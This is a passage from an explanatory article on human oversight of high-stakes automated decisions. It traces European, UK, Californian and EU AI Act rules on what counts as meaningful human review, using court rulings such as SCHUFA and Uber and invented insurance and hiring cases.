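# Human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions, and what it means to promise it to customers

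## Where a person can stand in an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means any arrangement that lets people check, change or stop what an automated system decides. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job, a flat, medical cover or a state benefit. Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software for many of these decisions, and a common response to the unease this causes is to have a human take part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reported that more than forty government policies in the United States required human oversight or involvement of some kind. Many companies also voluntarily tell their customers that a human is involved.

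A decision is automated when software sets its outcome, even if a person formally approves it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, makes this point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because it came from the system, the process is in effect automated. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool.

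### One insurance claim, from data to appeal

In an invented case, Ana, who is 71, breaks a hip. After surgery her doctor orders 21 days in a rehabilitation clinic, and the clinic sends the claim to her health insurer. The insurer uses a prediction tool bought from a software company. The software company, which builds the system, is usually called the developer, and the insurer, which uses it to make decisions about people, is called the deployer.

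The claim reaches the insurer as a diagnosis, an age, a procedure code and a few lines from the clinic. Long before, managers there chose which of these fields the tool would read and which claims it could settle alone. Suppose they let it refuse any days beyond the stay it predicts. Setting such rules is real human control, and may matter more than anything that happens later, but it works on classes of cases. The managers have never heard of Ana, who lives alone on a fourth floor without a lift. The form has no field for that, so no rule can take account of it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024), by researchers at the University of Vienna, distinguishes the "strategic" decision-maker, who introduces a system and sets its goals, from the "practical" one, who oversees its individual recommendations. In a test on a standard machine-learning dataset, practical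 decision-makers had a significant effect even when they could depart from only a limited number of recommendations. A company's managers and its reviewers can therefore push the same system toward different outcomes.

Next, the tool predicts a stay of 14 days and recommends refusing the other seven. At this point the insurer can route some claims to a nurse, such as those above a certain cost or those with contradictory records. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that passes a case to an official when income records conflict with the declared income. Whether a person reviews a case then depends on what triggers the handover. As the EDPS warns, automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing the case over. No nurse sees Ana's claim, because her records are consistent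 and the tool gives its prediction a high confidence score. The fact that makes the prediction wrong is missing from the data, so it cannot trigger a flag.

The insurer could instead require a doctor to approve every refusal, or give the doctor two hours to object before each refusal takes effect. The doctor sees nearly the same screen either way, but if the doctor is off sick, refusals pile up under the approval rule and all take effect under the objection rule. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the required approval a "gate" and the power to object a "switch". They point out that a widely used scale of automation puts the two at adjacent levels, as if they differed only in degree. Under either rule, a doctor's decision that departs from the software's output is an override, and it is a false override if the output was right and the doctor's decision wrong.

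Approving every case also takes time that reviewers may not have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. The task was a workshop exercise with nothing at stake for students, so it is better evidence of how the work feels than of how often such reviewers fail.

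Then the insurer sends Ana a notice. A quality team might check a sample of refusals before the letters go out, when it could still restore her seven days, or the following month, when it could help only later patients. For Baum and Laux, the distinction depends on whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, not on how many hours or days pass. Somebody may also monitor totals, such as refusals by diagnosis and age. Totals can reveal a fault that no single file would, such as a jump in refusals after a software update, but only after many people have received the letter.

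The last place a person can stand is in review on appeal, where someone reviews the decision only after the affected person objects. Ana objects and encloses a note from her doctor about the stairs, and a person reads her file for the first time. If she were too ill to write, no one would look at her claim. Large parts of European online regulation work this way. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the EU's Digital Services Act brings "appropriately qualified staff" into content moderation only after an initial decision that may be automated.

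### What "human in the loop" leaves open

All six of these arrangements are called "human in the loop", or are described to customers in equivalent terms, but they differ a good deal for Ana.

| What the person does | Can a refusal go out without this person? | Can this person change Ana's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the rules | Yes | Only in advance, through rules for all claims like hers |
| Approves each refusal | No | Yes |
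| Reviews flagged claims | Yes, if nothing flags the claim | Only if the software flags hers |
| Checks samples | Yes | Only if hers is in the sample and the letter has not left |
| Monitors totals | Yes | No, only the results of later claimants |
| Hears appeals | Yes | Only if she objects |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the loose use of "human in the loop" to three separate lineages. In aviation, the phrase meant an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons it meant someone who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning it meant a person whose responses further trained the model. Journalists and lawyers have since added another sense. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* applies the term to the European right to obtain human intervention in a decision a system has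 made, which is closer to Ana's appeal than to her doctor's approval button. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They chose that wording because most regulators think in those terms, but they also call it misleading because it hides the people who shape a system in other ways.

Specialists classify these positions differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a person who approves each decision "in" the loop, one who monitors and steps in on exceptions "on" it, and one who sets objectives and reviews totals "over" it. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and under heavy volume it becomes rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux use only "in" and "on", and place both the person who monitors totals and the person who sets rules "on" the loop, because decisions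 go ahead by default without either. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe layers instead of a loop: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A reader who finds any of these terms in a company's policy still has to ask what the person does and when.

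Oversight also depends on more than a person's position in the process. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to assign it, train people for it and give them the means to intervene. Laws and guidance that require "meaningful" human involvement set a similar standard. The exact test differs between laws, but roughly, the person must understand the output, consider the case and have the power to change the result. The opposite is nominal review, which takes place on paper but could not realistically change the outcome. Baum and Laux go further and argue that having to click "approve" for every decision does not in itself make someone an overseer, and that a well-prepared person with a switch can protect people better than a perfunctory one at a gate. They are right that a gate guarantees only that somebody acted, although their definition is stricter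 than ordinary usage, in which a doctor who approves every refusal plainly oversees something.

None of this shows that one position is correct for every use. EDPS (2026), a checklist on human intervention, recommends more formal oversight when the risk to the people affected is higher. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a mix of positions, with case-by-case approval reserved for high-value cases and vulnerable people. Under such a scheme, a person would probably review the refusal of a week of rehabilitation for a 71-year-old woman, but not the reimbursement of a pair of crutches.

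### Three reasons for wanting a person there

People who ask for a human in the process want that person to do different things. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying accountability, adding friction and serving as a "warm body". Most of the public argument draws on three purposes: catching the machine's errors, treating the affected person with respect, and having someone who must answer for the result. Faas and colleagues give similar reasons. They describe people as a practical fallback for faulty systems and, ethically, as a way to secure accountability and keep human judgment in decisions about people's lives.

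An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose Ana's insurer employs analysts who compare predicted stays with actual recoveries and correct the tool every month. They may well prevent more wrong refusals than any other staff it could hire. But nobody has considered Ana's case, so she can't be told who decided that 14 days were enough for her.

Suppose an employee telephones every patient before a refusal. The employee listens to Ana's story about the fourth floor but has no authority to change anything, so the error stands. People who oversee a whole system can also lack the authority to change it. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, around 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had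 no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A medical director might instead sign all the refusals, three hundred in a morning, so that each letter carries a name. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The director takes the blame for a choice that managers and developers made, which is why the EDPS warns against using a human presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

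The purposes can also conflict. Giving reviewers more freedom to depart from the software lets them account for Ana's stairs, but also lets them override correct decisions. Crootof and colleagues call the habit of adding a person to fix an algorithm's weaknesses, as though the strengths of the two simply added up, the "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at"). Whether reviewers catch more errors than they introduce is an empirical question, complicated by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. A customer could easily read all three purposes into the sentence "a doctor reviews every refusal", but it doesn't establish how much freedom the doctor has or whether the review reduces errors.

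### From the French law of 1978 to the present rules

The idea that no one should be judged by a machine alone entered European law through France. In 1974 the press and the public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a government project to link public registers through a single identifier for each person, and the government responded by appointing a commission. The report of the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few infringements of liberty by computer at that date, but the commission worried about the future. It observed that officials who based decisions on planning models, such as those engineers built for transport networks and river basins, generally could not analyse how the models worked. They had only common sense to set against an imposing scientific apparatus, so power tended to pass to the models' builders. The commission's first remedy was to urge decision-makers never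 to rely on a model's conclusions alone.

The government's bill of 1976 applied this idea to decisions about individuals, but only those made by courts and public administration. Parliament extended it to private bodies. The final text was printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) and enacted in January 1978. Under Article 2, no administrative or private decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour could have an automated profile as its sole basis. The rule for court decisions omitted the word "sole", so a judge could not base a judgment even partly on such a profile. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

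*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) describes a parliamentary report that discussed the use of "crime coefficients" in the United States. The report expressed fears that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that there would be a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though it acknowledged that human decisions might be fallible. The legislators' argument therefore rested on respect and answerability, and did not depend on people being more accurate than machines.

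The European Commission took up the French rule in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. The European Parliament added exceptions and a right to challenge the information and arguments behind a detrimental result. By 1992 the Commission was also concerned that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to a result from sophisticated software, because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. The 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law if there were safeguards, such as a chance for people to give their point of view.

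The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, keeps the rule in Article 22. FPF (2022), a report by the Future of Privacy Forum, also traces the article's French origins. During the negotiations, the Parliament asked for a stricter version covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and requiring a human assessment with an explanation. The compromise kept "solely", which gives companies a reason to add a person, because a decision with human involvement may fall outside the rule. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the worry that organisations would add superficial human involvement to escape their obligations, and finds that later policies began to call for "meaningful" involvement to prevent this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires people to oversee high-risk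 systems effectively. In Baum and Laux's reading, this shifts attention from whether a person was present to whether that person could do the job.

Ana reads in her insurer's brochure that medical professionals review its decisions, but she knows none of this background and can't see the process. She can't tell whether the review is real, meaning that someone with the time, information and authority could have given her the seven days. The brochure's statement may bind the insurer as a term of her contract. It may also be a material claim, one likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. If so, the insurer must have substantiation, which is evidence for a factual claim that a company must hold before making it.

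## When human involvement changes which rules apply

Whether a person really reviewed Ana's claim also affects which law governs the refusal. The EU, the UK and California have special rules for high-stakes decisions that software makes without enough human involvement. If a deployer involves a person enough, those rules don't apply. The deployer then avoids a ban in the EU, and in the UK and California it avoids duties such as giving people a way to challenge the software's decision. What counts as enough therefore matters a good deal to companies, and each of the three legal systems defines it differently.

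### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a state benefit has a legal effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes two examples of similarly significant effects from the regulation's preamble: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human involvement. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.

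European regulators read the right "not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition, though the text could also mean that it protects only people who object. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, later agreed with the regulators, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* According to Rijo, the European Commission has since tried to change that reading. Under a prohibition, an organisation that automates a significant decision breaks the law even if nobody complains, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

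Using health data requires a further justification. Ana's insurer used a tool that refused her seven days of care partly because of her diagnosis, and nobody had opened her file. If she lived in an EU country, the insurer would need her explicit consent or a legal ground of substantial public interest for such a decision.

It could avoid all this by having a doctor actually decide. EU data protection authorities warn in their guidelines, revised in February 2018, that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. As Metikoš (2023) summarises the requirement in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (roughly, "explain it to me one more time"), the intervention can't be merely symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence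 to change the decision. The guidelines add that this person should consider all the relevant data.

The guidelines set no minimum reading time and no expected rate of overrides. That is sensible, since a reviewer who always agrees with the software may be approving its decisions without checking them, or may have good software. A regulator therefore has to look at how the reviewer worked.

### When the score is the decision

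Two organisations can also split a decision, with one computing a score and the other employing the person who acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender turned the applicant down. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA maintained that it had made no decision, because the lender decided whether to lend.

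The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's account that lenders refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". Its reason, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was "a risk of circumventing Article 22". If only the lender's act counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which had not computed the score, but not from the agency that had.

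The uncertain question was whether a score is itself a decision. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough to qualify. The Court answered the question by looking at what lenders did with the score. An agency's legal position therefore depends on its customers' conduct, which it may not be able to observe. Bristows adds that the Court did not define "draws strongly". A lender that follows the score 99 times in 100 surely meets the description, but it is unclear whether one that follows it 70 times does.

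The ruling also applies beyond credit. If the software company itself ran the predictions on Ana's data and sent her insurer a number that the insurer almost always followed, the software company might be making an automated decision. A signature from a doctor at the insurer would not necessarily protect the software company. A company that only sells software for the insurer to run is in a different position, because the insurer then produces the prediction.

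### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled in a case against a company that did employ reviewers. London drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and the court gave three linked judgments on 4 April 2023. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes Uber's defence that software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the company's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees were supposed to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. As described, this process comes close to what the 2018 guidelines require, and the court of first instance had agreed with Uber on this point.

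The appeal court found that Uber had failed to explain how its employees influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, spoke to a driver before deciding on a permanent account closure. Because nothing showed that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", the court treated the decisions about these three drivers as solely automated. Fountain Court (2023), a note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" argument as the significant part of the ruling.

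The fourth driver lost because Uber said its staff had held a personal interview before closing the account, and the driver didn't dispute this. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. The difference between the drivers' cases was in the proof. An interview doesn't show that the interviewer was willing to change anything, and an employee can study a file properly without calling anyone. Uber might have won all four cases if it had had good records of what the two employees in Kraków looked at and how often they cleared a driver.

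Drivers who lost also had no right to an explanation. As Metikoš explains, the court held that this right applies only to solely automated decisions, so a human's final say removes it. Austria's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in 2020. For drivers who did qualify, the court rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In the Ola case, which concerned a fraud probability score and an earnings profile among other things, the court required the company to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision, according to WageIndicator. A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2023).

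In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over driver accounts deactivated between 2018 and 2022 on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, gives the ground as the "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to judge the quality of any review, and companies can learn less from this case about how much review is enough. The case does confirm that a temporary suspension can be significant, since a suspended driver earns nothing.

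Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

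### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British company may now automate most significant decisions if it provides the safeguards. Strict conditions remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

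The new text also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so decisions with meaningful human involvement fall outside the rules for solely automated ones. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but Article 22D allows a minister to declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

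Until a minister does so, the closest thing to a definition is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, says involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". It lists five criteria, which it does not regard as exhaustive. The person should:

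- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", and it wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part. Spot-checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The reviewer must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Of the six positions a person could hold in Ana's case, only approving each refusal and reviewing flagged claims could therefore satisfy the ICO, and the latter only for the claims that the software flags. A doctor with two hours to object would satisfy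 it only for the refusals the doctor examined.

Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. But the ICO treats simple rules differently. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software then rejects the others, the business made the decision and the software only applied it. If Ana's insurer had capped every stay after a hip fracture at 14 days, it could argue that its managers had made the decision. That cap might fall outside the rules, even though it is cruder than the policy in the example. A tool that predicts each patient's stay from personal data does more than apply a rule, because each prediction is a new judgment.

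One of the ICO's examples requires little of the human reviewer. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO calls this meaningful involvement, although the example doesn't mention the manager asking the employee about the lateness or looking at anything other than the system's records. The Amsterdam court would probably have wanted more information about the review.

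All this is still a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*). The previous guidance remains available until the final text replaces it (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). In September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions (UK government, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November the regulator's report on online advertising still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026). A statutory code of practice is to follow, and the regulator took evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

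### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, finalised the state's rules on automated decisions in July 2025. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the rules apply.

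Earlier drafts would have covered many of these tools even with a human reviewer involved. An informal 2023 draft covered technology that merely facilitated human decisions. The version released for formal comment in November 2024 covered technology that "substantially" facilitated them, meaning that its output was a key factor in a person's decision. The draft gave the example of a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor. However careful the reviewer was, the tool would still have been covered, because coverage depended on how much weight the score carried. The agency dropped the wording in 2025, after businesses complained that it covered too much. The European Parliament's "solely or predominantly" wording for the GDPR, which was not adopted, would have had a similar effect.

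The agency also shortened the list of decisions the rules cover. The final rules cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare services, but no longer list insurance, so a refusal by an insurer like Ana's may fall outside them. Businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. No regulator or court has yet applied the three conditions to a real reviewer.

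### Two hundred applicants in an hour

Suppose a company advertises for a warehouse supervisor and receives 200 applications. Software scores and ranks them, then recommends 20 applicants for interview. A manager named Marta has an hour to approve the list, an average of 18 seconds per applicant. She has had half a day's training on the scores, can open any application, and may move anyone up or down. She approves the list unchanged.

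Under the GDPR, Marta has authority and perhaps competence. It is less clear that she considered the relevant data, and after the Uber ruling her employer would have to show what she did. A log showing that she moved four applicants up, with a reason for each, would help a great deal, at least for those four. An unchanged list with timestamps would probably not be enough, and the employer would then need an exception to Article 22. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary before a contract, but their example is a business with tens of thousands of applications. A person can read the 200 that Marta's employer received, so the employer would probably be breaking the law. If an outside firm computed the ranking and employers nearly always followed it, that firm might have a problem under Article 22 too.

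The ICO's criteria lead to much the same conclusion. Marta meets them on timing, since no rejection has gone out, and on authority. But she would have to take account of the data behind 200 separate decisions, and the ranking consists entirely of profiling, which is a reason for closer scrutiny under Article 22A. The ICO has also published its expectations for automated decisions in recruitment, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The consequence is milder than in the EU, because the company may keep using the ranking if it provides the safeguards, unless the software used sensitive data such as an applicant's health.

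The answer is least clear in California. Marta knows how to read the scores and can change the result, so the outcome depends on what she analyses. If her screen has only names and scores, she isn't considering any other relevant information, and the rules apply. If each score appears beside a one-page application, her employer can argue that she weighed the two together, since the regulations set no minimum time. That argument is weak at 18 seconds a page but would be good at three minutes, even if she followed the ranking every time. Under the 2024 draft, it would have failed at any speed, because the ranking would still have been a key factor.

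Marta could instead spend the hour on the twenty applicants nearest the cut-off, giving each three minutes. All three tests apply to each person's decision separately, so those twenty decisions might pass, while the other 180 would remain automated. She would probably also do more good this way, since she is most likely to change the results of applicants near the cut-off.

### What people can demand when no human decided

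In some cases, a person who receives an automated decision can require the organisation to involve a human afterwards. The applicants Marta's employer rejected would have different rights in each place.

| Law | When the right applies | What the applicant can require |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22(3) | The decision was solely automated and relied on the contract or consent exception | Human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision |
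| UK, Article 22C | The decision was significant, solely automated and used personal data | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| California | The business used the technology for a significant decision without the required human involvement | To opt out of the technology, unless an exception applies |

In the EU, a law that authorises an automated decision must itself contain suitable safeguards. The right to human intervention, which means having a person look at the case, is separate from the right to contest the decision, which means disputing the result. A company that sends a complaint to an employee with no power to reopen the case therefore hasn't provided both. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should be able to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything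 new that the person sends in.

These rights lead to review on appeal, which British law treats differently from review before a decision is made. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically, where no human looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The possibility of a challenge doesn't make the original decision a human one, but it may be the safeguard that allows the bank to automate it. An employee's review before the decision can therefore take it outside the rules on automated decisions, whereas the same review after a complaint can help the bank comply with those rules.

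California gives people the right to opt out before the technology is used in their case. A business need not offer the opt-out if it instead lets people appeal to a human reviewer, which they can do only after a refusal. To qualify for this exception, the business must explain how to appeal, make the process easy, and let people submit supporting information. The reviewer must consider that information, know how to interpret the technology's output, and have the authority to change the decision.

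Employers in California may not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal. A separate exception covers technology that a business uses solely to assess whether someone can do a job, provided that it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Marta's rejected applicants could then have neither, although the employer would still owe them notice and access to certain information.

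### Do these exits reward nominal review?

One objection to all three laws is that they reward faking human review. Reading 200 applications for ten minutes each would take Marta about 33 hours. Openly letting the software decide would probably be unlawful in the EU and would bring extra duties elsewhere. But if nobody looks closely, an hour of clicking would secure the same exemption as the 33 hours of reading. The review would then give applicants no protection, and its existence on paper would remove rights they would otherwise have had. Metikoš raises a related problem that arises even when the review is real. A person may take the final decision while an algorithm plays a crucial part in it, and on the Amsterdam court's reading nobody then has to explain the algorithm.

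Regulators reply that nominal review doesn't exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. The 2018 guidelines explicitly reject fabricated human involvement, and the ICO excludes token gestures and expects records. In the Uber ruling, a court ruled against the company on this point even though it had written protocols and two reviewers for each case. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can't avoid the rules by relying on a bank employee's signature if the bank nearly always follows the agency's score.

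The reply is correct about the law, but whether it describes what companies can expect depends on somebody finding out what the human review involved, and the record there is less reassuring. The court of first instance accepted Uber's description of its reviewers, and the drivers needed a union and an appeal to overturn that finding. The French regulator issued its 2026 fine six years after receiving the complaint, in a case where it found there was no reviewer at all. A well-documented nominal review would be much harder to expose. A rejected applicant sees only a letter and cannot tell whether Marta spent three minutes or 18 seconds on the case.

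Lawmakers could remove the incentive for token human review by ending the exemption for decisions that involve a person. California's 2024 draft would have done this for any score that was a key factor in a decision. However, careful review would no longer qualify a company for an exemption either, so the law would give it no reason to pay for that review.

The UK has instead made it easier for employers to admit that a decision is automated. A note for employers from the legal publisher Chambers says that under the new Articles they can either accept that a process is automated, and provide the safeguards that follow, or make the human involvement real. An employer that may lawfully let the software decide has less reason to pretend that Marta does. California's appeal exception works in a similar way. Both probably reduce the number of sham reviewers, partly by allowing employers to have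 nobody look at an application until the applicant complains. That suits applicants who know they can complain and have something to add, but those who accept the rejection without question get no human review.

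## Laws and supplier terms that require a human

Marta's employer can choose between a careful human review and the extra duties that come with an automated decision. Other rules remove that choice. The EU's AI Act will require companies to assign people to oversee certain systems, while Medicare and several US states already require a clinician to review medical refusals. From January 2027, people in Colorado can ask for a human review after a refusal. Companies that sell access to AI models also require human review when customers use the models for high-stakes decisions, though these terms bind only those customers.

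### What the AI Act requires developers to build

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness or decides who qualifies for public benefits. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must meet the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight.

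As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Except for biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. It lists five things the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

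They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it goes wrong. Suppose the software that ranks Marta's 200 applicants underrates people whose work history is abroad. Marta can't discover that from one list. The developer has to test for such weaknesses and describe them in the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a developer could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning, and a person who knows about the bias may still follow the machine.

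They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. If a score of 62 means that an applicant resembles past employees, Marta should not read it as a 62 per cent chance of doing the job well. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that there is no settled way to measure how good an explanation is. They also warn of "fairwashing", in which an explanation tool wrongly indicates that a model is unbiased. An overseer with such a tool might trust a biased ranking more than they would without it.

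The fourth ability is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Marta therefore needs a way to move an applicant up the list or set the list aside. If the software emailed the rejections as soon as it ranked the applicants, her power to reverse them would be much less useful.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. This wording suits machinery better than a claims system. If someone stopped the tool that predicted Ana's stay, and the insurer treated every unprocessed claim as refused, stopping it would protect nobody. In a sensible safe state, claims would wait for a person and patients would keep their care in the meantime, but the Act leaves that choice to the developer and the deployer.

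A developer can provide all five abilities and still sell to an employer whose managers never use them. As Teodorescu and colleagues point out, Article 14 relies on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and people have often done this badly. Article 14 is best understood as a product-safety rule that ensures a system can be overseen but leaves the actual oversight to others.

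The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of the two checks may be enough. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match does the most harm in those fields, so the waiver could remove much of the rule's value.

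### Whom the deployer must assign

Under Article 26, an employer that deploys a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to present a risk. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

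Marta has authority over the shortlist and has had half a day's training. Whether the training is enough depends on what the tool's instructions require an overseer to know. "Support" is harder to define. An hour for 200 applications looks like poor support, but the Act sets no caseload and lets deployers organise their own staff. The developer's instructions can fill this gap, because the employer must follow them. If the developer instructs recruiters to read every application the software places near the cut-off, the employer must give Marta time to do so. A developer that wants to sell its software as a way to save labour has little reason to include such an instruction.

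The division of labour becomes more complicated when the developer builds on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They describe a hiring system with five stages: it extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores them against the job description and produces a shortlist, and then a recruiter decides. An outside supplier's model can handle several of the first four stages. The firm that assembles the system remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the supplier. The recruiter may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. For example, if the first stage misread an applicant's dates of employment, a recruiter who saw only the shortlist could not tell.

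Under Article 25, a company also takes on the duties of a provider, or developer, if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. If Marta's employer set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would have to satisfy Article 14 as well as Article 26.

### Not before December 2027

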